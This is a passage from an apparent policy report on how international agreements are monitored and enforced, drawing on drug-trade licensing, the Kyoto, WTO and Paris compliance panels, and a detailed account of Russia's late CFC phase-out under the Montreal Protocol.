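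Synthetic drugs have made domestic production easier. INCB (2026) points out that they are relatively simple to make and conceal, and that many of the chemicals needed for them have ordinary industrial uses. A ceiling in kilograms also restricts supply much less when a drug is potent. In its report for 2024, INCB cites estimates that Americans consumed 47 tonnes of heroin in 2016, and that 3 to 5 tonnes of fentanyl would have met the entire illegal demand for opioids. New substances are not covered until governments add them to the controlled list, and INCB concedes that governments cannot keep up. These examples concern traffickers, but a state that wanted to avoid the controls could use the same methods with much better laboratories.

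A state that cannot make the good can try to get it through a third country. Suppose a neighbour estimates that it needs 500 kilograms of a drug but needs only 300. Exporters can ship all 500 without breaking any rule, which leaves the neighbour 200 kilograms to pass on unofficially. Re-exporting the drug legally would require another pair of permits, so the neighbour will prefer to report the 200 kilograms as consumed. Only an accurate estimate or an inspection of its warehouses would expose this. Each country that can import without much scrutiny gives the target state another route.

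Some suppliers may also keep selling to a state that others refuse, because they gain the business the others gave up. The 1931 convention gave them a lawful excuse, since the exporting government alone judged whether a shipment was essential to humanity. Cooperation is easiest when there are few suppliers and the refused good is a small part of their trade. May thought the drug embargo suited its purpose because governments hesitate to carry out an impressive sanction if it does them more harm than the violation. Stopping morphine sales to a large state costs exporters far less than stopping all trade with it. Export licences for AI chips also rely on there being few suppliers, but refusing those sales costs the suppliers much more.

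Exports can exceed import ceilings when the rules on those ceilings are looser, as they are for psychotropic substances such as sedatives and stimulants. Governments supply assessments for these substances at the request of UN bodies, whereas the 1961 convention requires estimates for narcotic drugs. In 2023, INCB counted 150 cases in which exports of a psychotropic substance exceeded the importing country's assessment. The exporters came from 39 countries. In another 29 cases, exporting governments authorised sales to countries that had no assessment for the substance.

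Much of this may be due to outdated assessments rather than bad faith. INCB reports that 64 governments had not fully revised their assessments for at least three years, so a shipment could exceed the assessment and still meet a real medical need. INCB says the system continues to function well. But officials in exporting countries are supposed to check that a sale would not exceed the importing country's assessment before they approve it, and in 39 countries they either did not check or approved the sale anyway. If they often ignore the assessments of countries that are not hiding anything, they are unlikely to enforce the assessment of a large customer that is hiding something.

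### Punishment or monitoring?

A critic could object that trade licensing penalises a state rather than monitoring it, because a refused licence denies the state something it wants but reveals nothing about what happens inside its factories or hospitals. This objection is fair for bans on trade with states outside an agreement. If such a state buys no Schedule 2 chemicals from any party, there are no new permits to examine.

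When trade continues under licence, every shipment produces evidence. In 2024, the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) contacted 18 countries about possible excess imports or exports it had found in the previous year's trade data. Only six had replied by November. INCB could still identify the shipments in question, because exporting and importing governments report the same trade separately. The importing government also returns a note with each export authorisation, which allows a similar check. If the exporting government licensed 40 kilograms and the importing government confirms only 25, investigators know which 15 kilograms to look for and who last handled them.

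Permits can also give governments warning before goods move. Exporting governments use an online system to notify importing governments of planned shipments of precursors, the chemicals used to make drugs. According to UN News (2026), more than 190 countries and territories used it to monitor over 34,000 planned shipments in 2025. An importing government that does not recognise the buyer can object before the chemicals leave, but only if it has been told about the shipment.

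Refusing all licences can cut off the information that applications provide. Once exporters turn a state away completely, it makes its remaining purchases through smugglers and front companies, which do not apply for licences. A government that mainly wants to know what a large state is buying may learn more by licensing limited quantities with conditions than by selling nothing, although the state then gets some of the goods.

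Permits also reveal little about what happens after delivery. In 1950, May compared drugs with atomic energy and argued that drug control is useful even if it only corrects violations after they occur. He thought atomic control would need close and continuous inspection by international officers, because they would have to discover an intended violation much earlier.

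## What can a compliance panel do about a large state?

Late reports, customs records and export permits can suggest that a state is over its limit, but somebody still has to decide whether it has broken the agreement and what should happen next. If each government decides for itself, a small one can do little about a large state. Recent environmental treaties also let one party start a formal dispute with another, but Victor (1996) found in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* that no party had ever done so, despite many breaches. A compliance panel lets the parties deal with a breach without one government having to sue another.

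### How panels are built

*Non-Compliance Procedures and Mechanisms and the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Treves, Pineschi and colleagues, 2009) covers fifteen of these procedures, some of which were then drafts. The procedures differ in details that matter more when the accused state is large.

Most compliance panels are small. The Montreal Protocol's has ten members, and Victor thinks its size helps it work efficiently. Parties usually divide the seats by region, so no large state has the permanent seat and veto that some have on the UN Security Council. Under the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement on climate change, members serve as individual experts rather than as delegates, but governments nominate them and may employ them.

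Someone also has to open the case. A state can usually report itself, and one that is trying to comply but can't may do so to get help. Another party can often file a complaint, but it has to accuse a government it trades with. The secretariat sees every report and could start many cases, but it works for all the parties, including the accused. Victor found the Montreal Protocol's secretariat "highly reluctant" to use this power. A few treaties, including the Aarhus Convention on access to environmental information, accept complaints from the public. Against a large state, the most useful rule is probably to open a case automatically when a report is missing, so that no government has to make the accusation.

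The evidence usually begins with the state's own reports, so anything missing from them is also missing from the case. Independent experts may review the reports, and some panels accept information from other organisations. Many panels can only recommend a response, which a meeting of all the parties must approve. If that meeting decides by consensus, the accused state can block the decision.

Kyoto, the WTO and Paris handle these matters differently:

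| | Kyoto enforcement branch | WTO compliance panel | Paris committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 10 individuals | Usually the 3 panellists from the original case | 12 individuals |
| Who opens a case | Expert reviewers, any party or the state itself | Either side in the original dispute | The committee, if a report is missing, or the state itself |
| Main evidence | Emissions reports and expert reviews | Arguments and documents from both sides | The record of what each state has filed |
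| Can the accused block it? | No, but it could appeal against a finding of excess emissions | Yes, since 2019, by filing an appeal that nobody can hear | Only if the case concerns the quality of its reports |
| Strongest response | Suspended trading rights and a deduction from future allowances | Permission for the winner to retaliate | A public finding or recommendation |

### Kyoto's deduction and Canada's exit

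The 1997 Kyoto Protocol limited the emissions of most developed countries from 2008 to 2012. Each country had a stock of allowances, one for each tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in other gases, and could buy more from countries with some to spare. The compliance rules aimed to "facilitate, promote and enforce" these commitments, according to a draft from the UN climate convention (UNFCCC, 2005), under which Kyoto was negotiated. The rules created a committee with ten members in an advisory branch and ten in an enforcement branch.

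The enforcement branch could suspend a country's right to trade allowances if the country did not account for its emissions properly. Greece lost its trading rights in April 2008 because its system for estimating emissions was inadequate, and regained them in November after repairing the system (UNFCCC, 2008). The branch later suspended Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine, which had spare allowances to sell and so could lose money. All three regained their rights after fixing their accounts. Canada also came before the branch in 2008, because its electronic registry of allowances was late. It had the registry running before the branch reached a decision, and the branch took no further action.

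A country that exceeded its limit faced a different penalty. It first had some time to buy allowances to cover the excess. If it was still over, the branch would deduct 1.3 tonnes per tonne of excess from its allowances for the next period.

Suppose a country has allowances for 1,000 million tonnes, emits 1,100 million and buys no more. It is 100 million tonnes over, so it loses 130 million from its next limit. If that limit is 900 million, it may emit only 770 million. The extra 30 million works like interest, at about 5.4 per cent a year if each period lasts five years.

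The country pays no money for exceeding its limit, though. If it emits 900 million tonnes in the second period, it exceeds its reduced limit by 130 million, and 169 million is deducted from its limit for the third. The deduction keeps growing, but the country makes the extra cuts only if it eventually decides to meet a limit. The country also helps negotiate each new limit, so it can demand a higher one to offset the deduction, or refuse any limit at all.

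Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it. In December 2011 the government gave notice that it was leaving the protocol, and its environment minister put the cost of staying at about 14 billion Canadian dollars. He also objected that the protocol did not limit the emissions of the United States, which had never ratified it, or of China, which had no target.

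The Kyoto Protocol allowed any party to leave with a year's notice, so Canada's exit took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the first commitment period ended. Countries that stayed had until November 2015 to buy allowances to cover any excess emissions, and the enforcement branch could not judge their totals before then. By that time Canada had been out of the protocol for almost three years and had no second-period allowances that the branch could deduct from.

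Canada could have avoided the deduction without leaving. Japan and Russia remained parties but accepted no limit for the second period. If either had exceeded its first limit, the branch would have had no second-period limit from which to subtract 130 million tonnes.

The deduction also had a weak legal basis. Article 18 of the protocol required an amendment before a compliance procedure could have binding consequences, but the parties adopted the rules by an ordinary decision (27/CMP.1). A large state could have stayed in the protocol, kept its target and still argued that the deduction did not bind it.

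When Canada left, the panel lost its power over it, but the other parties still had most of the information. Canada remained a party to the older climate convention and kept reporting its emissions under it, so anyone could see how far it had missed its target.

UNFCCC's *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms* (2025) announced that the Kyoto mechanism had concluded its work. Every country that still had an emissions limit at the end of the first commitment period met it, some by buying allowances. The threat of a deduction from future allowances may have helped countries comply, but the country most likely to face one had withdrawn from the protocol.

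### From a cotton ruling to a payment

When a state that has lost a WTO case claims to have corrected its laws and the winner disagrees, Article 21.5 of the WTO's dispute rules lets a compliance panel decide who is right. If the panel finds that the losing state has not complied, the winner can ask to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs, and arbitrators settle the amount if the two sides disagree. The losing state cannot veto the panel's report, because WTO members adopt it unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it.

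In 2002 Brazil complained to the WTO that US subsidies led American farmers to grow more cotton and held down the world price. A panel agreed with most of the complaint in 2004, and the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the main findings in 2005. The United States then repealed a programme that had paid mills and exporters to buy American cotton. It also changed its export credit guarantees, under which it promised to repay lenders if foreign buyers of US crops defaulted. But it kept the payments to farmers that rose when prices fell.

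Brazil asked for a compliance panel in 2006. The panel found in December 2007 that the United States had still not complied, and the Appellate Body agreed in June 2008.

In 2009 arbitrators allowed Brazil to retaliate by $147.3 million a year for the price-linked payments, plus an amount that varied with the use of the credit guarantees. Brazil calculated the total for 2010 at about $829 million. For retaliation above a certain level, it could also suspend its obligations to protect American patents and copyrights.

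The option to suspend patents helped make up for the difference in size between Brazil and the United States. Higher tariffs would have raised prices in Brazil while affecting only a small part of the US economy. Suspending patents would have hurt American companies with influence in Washington and might have made some products cheaper for Brazilians.

Brazil published a list of about 100 American goods that would face higher tariffs from 7 April 2010. Just before that date, the United States offered to pay 147.3 million dollars a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers while the two governments worked towards a settlement. In return, Brazil would postpone the tariffs. In effect, the United States paid Brazil's cotton industry in order to keep subsidising its own. It stopped the regular payments in 2013. In 2014, after Congress had replaced the main cotton programmes, it ended the dispute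 with a final payment of 300 million dollars.

The case shows that a panel can influence a large state, at least when the winning country can threaten industries that matter to that state. But the dispute took twelve years, and much of what Brazil got was money rather than compliance. Benin and Chad, whose farmers sold cotton into the same depressed market, had joined only as third parties and gained no right to retaliate.

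A state in Brazil's position would now find it harder to get that far. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. The WTO cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, so a losing state can stop a case by appealing. The United States did this in January 2023, after panels ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium.

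If the cotton dispute had taken place under these conditions, the United States could have stopped it with an appeal in 2004, before any ruling became binding. Even if the first ruling had become binding, the United States could have stopped the case in 2007 by appealing against the compliance panel's report. Brazil could still have cited the panel's findings, which carry some weight, but it would not have had the WTO's permission to retaliate.

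As a partial substitute, Brazil, China, the European Union and others have agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators, but the United States has not joined. Brazil also passed a law in 2022 that allows it to retaliate if an opponent blocks a case by appealing. Brazil would then be acting on its own authority, and the United States could treat the retaliation as a breach and retaliate in turn.

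### The Paris committee's first cases

The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own emissions target and has no equivalent of Kyoto's enforcement branch. Article 15 created a committee that describes itself as "non-adversarial and non-punitive", according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). The committee can talk to a late state, help it find money or advice, recommend an action plan and issue a finding that a report is missing. It cannot fine the state, suspend its rights or judge whether its target is high enough.

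Every party must submit a new climate plan (a nationally determined contribution, or NDC) every five years. Most must also report progress every two years, although the poorest countries and small island states may choose when to report. If a party does not submit a required document, the committee opens a case without waiting for another party to complain.

The latest plans were due in February 2025, and only 15 parties met the deadline. IISD's *15 of 195 Parties to Paris Agreement Meet Deadline* cites an estimate by Carbon Brief, a climate news site, that the late countries produced 83 per cent of global emissions. An analysis by campaigners, printed in Scoop's *COP30*, listed China and India among the G20 members that still had not filed by the end of September.

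The committee opened 208 cases during 2025 over missing plans and reports. The number of parties with new plans then rose quickly:

| Date | Parties with a new plan |
|---|---|
| February 2025, the deadline | 15 |
| 2 October 2025 | About 64 |
| 27 March 2026 | 139 |
| 10 July 2026 | 149 |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 |

The last count comes from UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft that governments did not adopt. Most of the earlier counts come from the committee's own records. It is hard to tell how many of the plans governments filed because of the committee's letters. The largest increase came between October 2025 and March 2026, when 75 parties filed, but the annual climate summit also fell in those months, and governments may have wanted a plan ready for it. In early 2025, before any letter arrived, many had already said they would file later that year.

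C2ES, an American climate policy institute, counted roughly 59 cases still pending in August 2026. That matches the total of the committee's July figures, which were 45 parties without a new plan and 14 without all their mandatory reports. Some parties had also missed the later dates by which they had promised to file, and the committee decided to write to them again.

Twelve parties had not answered any of the committee's letters. UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026) records that the members disagreed in July, as they had in March, about whether to name them, and put off the decision. They invited all twelve to a consultation instead. UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs* relays a report that the committee named the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea in its annual report that autumn. The other nine had filed something or replied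 by then.

Either the prospect of being named or the invitation may have prompted some of those nine, but neither puts much pressure on a large state. The committee named only parties that had neither filed nor replied, so a government with a well-staffed foreign ministry can avoid being named by answering a letter. UA.News lists Egypt, Vietnam and Argentina among about 30 states, most with low emissions, that still had no new plan, but the committee did not single them out in the same way.

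The United States met the committee's test by filing its plan in December 2024, well before the deadline, and left the agreement just over a year later. The government that took office in January 2025 had no intention of carrying out the plan, but the committee had no case to open over it because the plan had been filed. In July 2026 the committee complained that the public registry still marked some plans from countries that were not parties as "active".

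The committee has more trouble with reports that arrive but contain serious errors. It may examine "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in them only if the state concerned consents, so a large state can refuse. By July 2026 expert reviewers had completed 84 reviews, but the committee had not agreed on when an error counts as significant or persistent.

Members also disagree about which countries must submit some of the reports. Developed countries must report every two years how much climate finance they expect to provide. Some members think a country counts as developed if it says so in its own report, while others want to use a list in the 1992 climate convention. Until they settle this, a rich country that is not on the list can skip the report, and the committee cannot say it missed a deadline. The committee is also short of money and had to consult one late party online in July.

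### Do soft panels keep large states in?

Supporters of soft panels argue that a large state will accept outside scrutiny only if it cannot lead to a penalty. Victor's findings on the Montreal Protocol give this some support. Countries that doubted they could meet the treaty's strict limits were reluctant to give its panel stronger powers. They could accept either strict limits or a powerful panel more easily than both.

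Kyoto gives this view only limited support, because the emissions limits seem to have mattered more to the United States and Canada than the compliance panel did. The United States rejected the protocol in March 2001, months before the parties agreed on the compliance rules in Marrakech, so the deduction for missing a target cannot have been the main reason. US senators had already objected in 1997 to a treaty without limits for developing countries. In 2011, Canada complained about the cost of meeting its target and the lack of limits on its competitors.

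The United States has now left the Paris Agreement twice, even though the agreement's compliance panel is soft. The Straits Times' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* reports that the UN estimated in 2025 that countries' plans would cut global emissions by 10 per cent by 2035, but lowered its estimate to 6 per cent in 2026. The estimate fell partly because the UN removed the United States from the calculation, and partly because it replaced its guesses about missing plans with the plans themselves.

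It is also difficult to tell from the negotiations whether a state will accept a strong panel later. Climate Action Network (2021), a coalition of campaign groups, notes that the Umbrella Group fought hard in Marrakech for a procedure to restore suspended trading rights. The Umbrella Group included Canada, Japan and Russia. The coalition took this as a sign that these states expected the compliance system to bind them fully. Canada left the protocol about a decade later, and Japan and Russia refused emissions limits for the second period.

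Whether a soft panel works seems to depend largely on what it asks for. Writing a report is much easier for a government than closing factories or cutting farm subsidies. In the Montreal Protocol's early years, its panel asked parties in 16 persistent cases of missing data to explain themselves. Four did not cooperate, but half of those it questioned brought some data with them or sent it shortly before the meeting. Victor saw direct influence only where compliance was fairly easy. Critics say soft panels let large states delay, and the missed promises in the Paris cases partly support them. But most parties did file eventually, and a late plan is still useful if the government means to carry it out.

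Stronger threats worked best on states that needed something from the treaty. Mauritania responded almost at once when it risked losing money from the Montreal Protocol's fund. A rich state receives no such money, so a panel would have to threaten its trade, which can backfire. At the WTO, the United States partly complied with the cotton ruling and paid compensation for the rest, but it later disabled the appeals stage while remaining a member.

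The case for keeping a panel soft is reasonable if its main job is to obtain information, but much weaker if others rely on it to enforce costly limits. The Paris committee could be allowed to examine faulty reports without the state's permission and still impose no penalty. This would give other governments evidence to use in their own decisions on trade or aid. But a large state could block that change, because the parties to the Paris Agreement make such decisions by consensus. Stiell (2026), in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, reported that their summit that year could not reach consensus even on its main closing text.

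## What happened when Russia missed the CFC deadline?

Russia could not end its production and use of CFCs by 1 January 1996, the Montreal Protocol's deadline for industrialised countries, and did not do so until 2001. In the 1990s the protocol's parties used reports, trade limits and a compliance panel together on Russia.

The Soviet Union joined the protocol in 1988 on the same terms as other industrialised countries. Russia took over most of its CFC factories, and in January 1992, within a month of the Soviet Union's collapse, it ratified an amendment that added more chemicals to the protocol's list. That November the parties met in Copenhagen and brought the CFC deadline forward from 2000 to 1996. A new date for chemicals already on the list binds every party without ratification, so the 1996 deadline applied to Russia.

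In 1992 Russia made about a tenth of the world's supply of these chemicals, according to the World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004). *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman, 1996) describes it as the main source for at least 20 formerly communist countries. If the other parties had stopped all of Russia's trade, those countries would have lost the gas for their refrigerators, and some might have turned to smugglers.

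### How a plea for time became a case

Russia first warned the parties in October 1994. In May 1995, speaking also for Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine, it told a working group that the five countries might not meet their obligations. Its prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, then sent a letter. According to Victor, the five countries wanted another five years and planned to ask for them directly at the annual meeting of the parties.

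The request went to the Implementation Committee instead. In 1987 the protocol's negotiators had run out of time to design a compliance procedure, so they promised one in a short article and left the details to legal experts. The parties adopted an interim version in 1990, with a committee of five members, and the final version in 1992, with a committee of ten. Under the fourth paragraph of the procedure, a party that cannot comply "despite its best bona fide efforts" may write to the secretariat and explain why. The committee then looks for an amicable solution and makes a recommendation to the meeting of the parties. The meeting has a list of three types of response: assistance (item A), cautions (item B) and the suspension of rights under the protocol, including trade (item C).

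In August 1995 the committee decided that the statement and the letter amounted to a submission under the fourth paragraph, although Russia had not mentioned that paragraph. The five countries had therefore in effect reported themselves. Russia and Bulgaria both sat on the committee at the time, and UNEP lists a Russian deputy minister among the members at that meeting. Werksman found no Russian hostility to the decision. Russia had a practical reason to cooperate, because it hoped a fund would pay for new equipment, and that fund wanted the committee to approve Russia's plans.

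The committee took Russia's case first. Russia was a major producer, while the other four mainly used the chemicals, and it was the only one that had not reported its data. Its delegate said that several agencies held the figures, and that Russia could only estimate its imports and exports because there had been no strict border controls within the former Soviet Union until 1995. He added that most of the data existed and that Russia would put them into the required format. The committee reminded him that the protocol accepts best estimates where actual figures are missing.

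It also found that a new government decree contained too little detail to support a recommendation. It asked Russia for production and consumption figures and a schedule for reaching compliance, and warned that it might propose limits on the country's trade.

A panel of technical experts that advised the committee expected Russia, Belarus and Ukraine to be about four years late, and Bulgaria and Poland about two. The experts could also visit a country quietly to collect data, which would have been more controversial if the committee had done it. They noted that doing nothing might end CFC use sooner, because companies that depended on the chemicals would go bankrupt, but that thousands of people would lose their jobs.

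### What the parties decided

The committee met the Russian delegation again in November 1995, but they did not agree on monitoring and trade. The committee therefore sent its recommendations to the parties' meeting in Vienna without Russia's full consent. The parties adopted most of them that December in UNEP's *Decision VII/18*.

The decision did not grant the extra five years. The committee had pointed out that nothing in the protocol allowed a later deadline for a single party. But the parties accepted that the phase-out would be gradual, and so in effect conceded that Russia would be in breach for some time.

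They asked Russia to explain by the end of January 1996 what political backing its phase-out plan had, how it would finance and administer the plan, and how it would enforce its trade rules. Russia also had to submit yearly progress reports covering its trade with its neighbours and with developing countries, as well as the usual annual data.

The limit on exports was less clear. The decision allowed Russia to sell to industrialised parties in the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics that included Belarus and Ukraine, if it made sure that nobody there resold the chemicals. This implied that Russia could not sell to other industrialised countries. The text did not mention direct sales to developing countries, which could still lawfully buy CFCs for their basic needs. Some developing countries competed with Russia in that market and wanted the parties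 to exclude it, and the vague wording was a compromise. In 1996, Werksman still thought it was unclear whether the parties had imposed a ban at all.

The parties also recommended financial help, but said that if questions arose about Russia's reports or actions, donors should pay only once Russia had settled them with the committee. Russia could not use the protocol's own fund, which serves developing countries and to which it owed over 54 million dollars. The money came from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a separate international fund. After approving a first project, the GEF's council asked for the committee's opinion before releasing more. It then decided to release the second instalment only once the ozone secretariat confirmed that Russia had answered the committee's questions satisfactorily. The committee could only make recommendations, but these conditions gave it a say over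 tens of millions of dollars.

### Why Russia could not block the decision

Russia objected most strongly to the trade limits. It argued that the parties had to use the list of responses in order, starting with assistance, but had skipped to the harshest. It also called the Soviet collapse force majeure, an event beyond a state's control that excuses it from meeting its obligations. And it pointed out that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the original protocol.

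The last point was weak, because Russia had ratified the 1990 amendment. Neither Russia nor the committee discussed these legal arguments in detail, and Werksman concludes that Russia raised them to win sympathy. Russia could have made better arguments. The deadline was still three weeks away, so Russia had not yet missed it, and the parties were holding it responsible for resales by buyers in other countries.

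Russia demanded a vote. The secretariat replied that, by the parties' usual practice, a decision still passes by consensus if only one party objects. The parties had overridden an objection only once before, when Japan had a technical concern about the legal status of the protocol's fund. In the WTO, a losing state can now stall a case by appealing, but Russia had no similar option. It might have been able to block the decision if another party had joined its objection, since the practice covered only a lone objector. But Belarus and Ukraine, its closest partners in the case, had already agreed to stop their own exports.

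Russia reserved the right to reconsider how it carried out the protocol, but it did not leave. If it had left, it could have lost its sales to developing countries, and it depended heavily on the goodwill of the protocol's strongest government supporters.

### Why consumption fell

Russia's CFC consumption fell by 41 per cent, from 20,990 ozone-weighted tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996, but the limit for 1996 was zero, apart from exempted uses. Including the other chemicals due to be phased out that year, Russia's total was 13,955 tonnes, and UNEP's *Decision X/26* records that none of it fell under an exemption for essential uses.

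Russia had begun to set annual quotas for each factory in 1996. The World Bank's *Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phase-Out Project* (1999) gives the totals for the two main CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12:

| Year | Production, tonnes | Quota, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 37,256 | None |
| 1996 | 15,862 | 35,000 |
| 1997 | 14,286 | 17,000 |
| 1998 | 11,914 | 9,900 |

The quotas exclude special permits for exports and emergencies, and the 1998 production figure is unofficial and comes from the factories. In 1996 the factories made less than half of what their quotas allowed, so the quotas cannot have caused the fall. In 1998, when the quota was tight, production exceeded it by about 2,000 tonnes. Permitted exports account for at most 1,038 tonnes of that excess. The rest was either covered by emergency permits or produced in breach of the quota.

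Foreign aid cannot explain the drop in 1996 either. The GEF's grant took effect only at the end of September, and the first factory it paid to convert, an aerosol plant in the North Caucasus, stopped using CFCs in mid-1998. The World Bank attributes most of the decline to falling industrial production. Russia's largest maker of household refrigerators, for example, had been producing 750,000 a year but had effectively stopped production by the end of 1996.

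Exports fell even faster than consumption. Under the protocol's definition of consumption, production minus consumption gives a rough figure for net exports. Russia's CFC production fell from about 39,300 ozone-weighted tonnes in 1995 to 16,770 in 1996, and its net exports fell from about 18,300 ozone-weighted tonnes to 4,400. The limits the parties set in Vienna may have contributed, but Russia began to enforce its export controls only in July 1996. The deadline Russia missed also applied to its customers in other industrialised countries, and it ended most of their lawful demand at the start of 1996.

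### Checking Russia's trade

In late 1996, the parties formally recorded Russia's breach in UNEP's *Decision VIII/25* and asked for more detail about its trade. By February 1997, Russia was to report the supplier, recipient and terms of delivery for its imports and exports, and whether the chemicals were new or recycled. The distinction mattered because the protocol treated recycled CFCs more leniently, and a trader could pass off new ones as recycled.

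Russia provided the details, and some of the countries it named then sent clarifications. This applied the mirror data method to a single country under suspicion. In UNEP's *Decision IX/31*, the parties noted that Russia had exported new and reclaimed chemicals to both developing and industrialised countries in 1996, but that since July of that year it had sold only to developing countries and CIS members. This settled in practice the question that the vague 1995 wording had left open.

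Partners' records could not reveal unrecorded sales. Werksman cites a Worldwatch Institute report that illegal imports into the European Union from Russia and Estonia in 1994 equalled the amount the EU allowed its own factories to make that year. Victor reported in 1996 that many observers privately doubted Russia's data but could not independently verify them. He expected controls in the importing countries to matter more than Russia's lax export controls.

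The domestic figures did not match either. The World Bank estimated that Russian factories made 10,383 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals for the home market in 1998, but put home consumption at about 7,100 tonnes. The difference could be due to smuggling, or to stockpiles or small users that nobody had counted.

### Paying factories to close

By 1998 Russia had made new commitments to cut its CFC consumption to 6,280 tonnes in 1999 and to stop producing and consuming CFCs and several other chemicals by 1 June 2000. As long as it kept to this plan, the parties would treat it like a party in good standing and support further aid. They also formally cautioned Russia that if it failed, they would consider suspending its rights, and they mentioned stopping other countries from supplying it with CFCs. Because Russia made its own CFCs, this threat was less serious than it would have been for a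 country that imported them.

A separate programme, the Special Initiative, dealt with the factories that made CFCs. While CFCs were cheap and plentiful, the companies that used them had little reason to switch, and the producers would keep meeting the demand unless someone paid them to stop. In October 1998, donors agreed in Moscow to compensate all seven producers. Ten countries and the GEF provided about 27 million dollars.

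The World Bank planned to pay the factories 30 per cent of the money once all seven had signed agreements, and the other 70 per cent after independent experts had verified that every plant had closed for good. Because the first payment required all seven signatures, no producer could stay out and take over the others' customers. The Russian government also had to ban production before the grant could take effect.

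Russia's CFC production rose before it stopped, from 14,196 ozone-weighted tonnes in 1998 to 18,778 in 1999 and 28,975 in 2000, according to the World Bank's later report. Some of this was planned, as the 1999 quotas included 10,430 tonnes for stocks that producers could sell after the closure, in addition to 6,998 for ordinary use. But Russia missed its targets for 1999 and 2000, and stopped making CFCs on 20 December 2000, more than six months after the date it had promised.

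The parties did not carry out their threat. Russia had ended production by the time they met in 2001, and in UNEP's *Decision XIII/17* they noted the missed targets, welcomed the closures and imposed no penalty. *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*, from the environmental news site edie, says that the companies received their money after the plants were confirmed closed, and that the World Bank would monitor the sites for another five years. In 2002, UNEP's *Decision XIV/35* recorded that Russia's data for 2001 showed a complete phase-out of the chemicals for which it had missed the targets.

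In 2009 Russia committed a smaller breach by exporting 70.2 tonnes of HCFCs, the less harmful gases that replaced many CFCs, to a country that had not joined the relevant amendments. If all of it was HCFC-22, the most common of these gases, that was less than 4 tonnes on the ozone-weighted scale. The parties knew about the sale because Russia had reported it, so a decade after the closures its reports were still complete enough to reveal a fairly minor violation. In UNEP's *Decision XXIII/27* (2011), the parties found Russia in breach of the ban on trade with non-parties but decided that its new controls made further action unnecessary.

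### Did help or pressure work?

Scholars disagree about what to conclude from a case like this. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes held that states mostly break treaties because they lack the capacity to comply, so others should help them. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that states often comply because treaties require little of them. They argued that a treaty that requires a state to give up something valuable needs penalties that outweigh the gains from cheating.

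Russia's record before 1996 fits the second view better. It met every limit on production and consumption through 1995, but Werksman recounts that Russia itself attributed this to the economic slump rather than to any policy. Its compliance was therefore almost no evidence of whether the treaty had changed its behaviour, and Russia went into breach as soon as the limit required larger cuts than the slump had caused.

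The late data support both views. Russia was a new state with scattered records and open borders, and it had trouble counting its trade. But its delegate said that most of the figures existed, and Victor notes that Russia supplied its full baseline data only when the committee would not approve its plan without them. Russia needed some help with its reports, but the prospect of losing aid seems to have made it produce the data it already had.

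The case offers little evidence that penalties work. The export limits still let Russia sell to its most promising lawful market, and their effect is hard to separate from that of the collapse in demand elsewhere. After Russia received a caution in 1998, its production doubled in two years. Supporters of penalties could fairly reply that the Russian government had no reason to fear this penalty, so the case shows only that a weak threat failed.

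The closures are the hardest part of the case to attribute to either explanation. Chayes and Chayes could say that the money removed an obstacle, since a government in a depression could hardly afford to shut seven industrial employers. Downs and his colleagues could say that the factories closed because keeping them open had become the more expensive choice. The two explanations differ on whether the donors could safely have paid everything in advance, as they could have if lack of money had been the only problem. The donors held back 70 per cent until experts had checked the plants, which shows that they did not rely on goodwill alone.

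Help also had a drawback that the first theory tends to leave out. The World Bank found that its generous support for Russian staff and experts had allowed the government to withdraw its own resources. The government contributed no money to the investments. In the programme's last years, the ministry in charge delayed routine decisions so long that about 7.7 million dollars went unspent, even though sixteen approved projects were waiting for funding. The economy was recovering by then, so a lack of interest seems a likelier cause of the delays than a lack of means.

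Consumption would probably have fallen substantially without any of these measures, because so many of the factories that used CFCs were failing. Production would have been much less likely to end permanently. The plants could still make about 140,000 tonnes a year, and their output in 2000 showed how quickly they could expand. At most, the case supports the conclusion that making payment conditional on verified closure turned a temporary slump into a permanent phase-out.

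The approach worked on a large state that was unusually short of money and had little to lose by closing old plants. The donors bought out almost half of the world's remaining capacity to make CFCs and halons, which are related fire-fighting chemicals. They paid about 20 cents per kilogram of annual capacity, or about 90 cents per kilogram of the plants' final-year output. A rich state with a profitable industry would have asked for far more, and it would not have needed the committee's approval to pay for new equipment.

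## How does technical verification differ from reports, licences and panels?

Reports, licences and panels rely mainly on documents, which somebody can falsify or fail to send. Technical verification involves checking the factory or the gas itself, using either an inspector on site or an instrument that may be hundreds of kilometres away. For example, the donors who paid Russia to close its CFC plants held back most of the money until independent experts had checked each site.

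| | State's own reports | Trade licences | Compliance panels | Technical verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is observed | What the state writes down | Goods that cross a border | The case file, mostly reports | Sites, or traces such as gas in the air |
| Who holds the data | The state, then the secretariat | The exporting and importing governments | The panel and the secretariat | The inspectors, or whoever runs the instruments |
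| Whose consent is needed | The reporting state's | The exporting government's | The parties' in advance, sometimes also the accused state's | The host state's for inspections, but not for instruments outside its borders |
| How quickly a breach shows | Often 9 to 21 months later | Sometimes before the goods leave | Months to years after a report | At once on a site visit, but years later in the air |
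| Typical false alarms | Double counting, blank cells | Goods in transit, outdated estimates | Late parties that kept within their limits | Unusual winds, leaks from old products |
| Typical misses | Whatever the state leaves out | Goods made at home or smuggled | Whatever the reports leave out | Undeclared sites, regions without stations |
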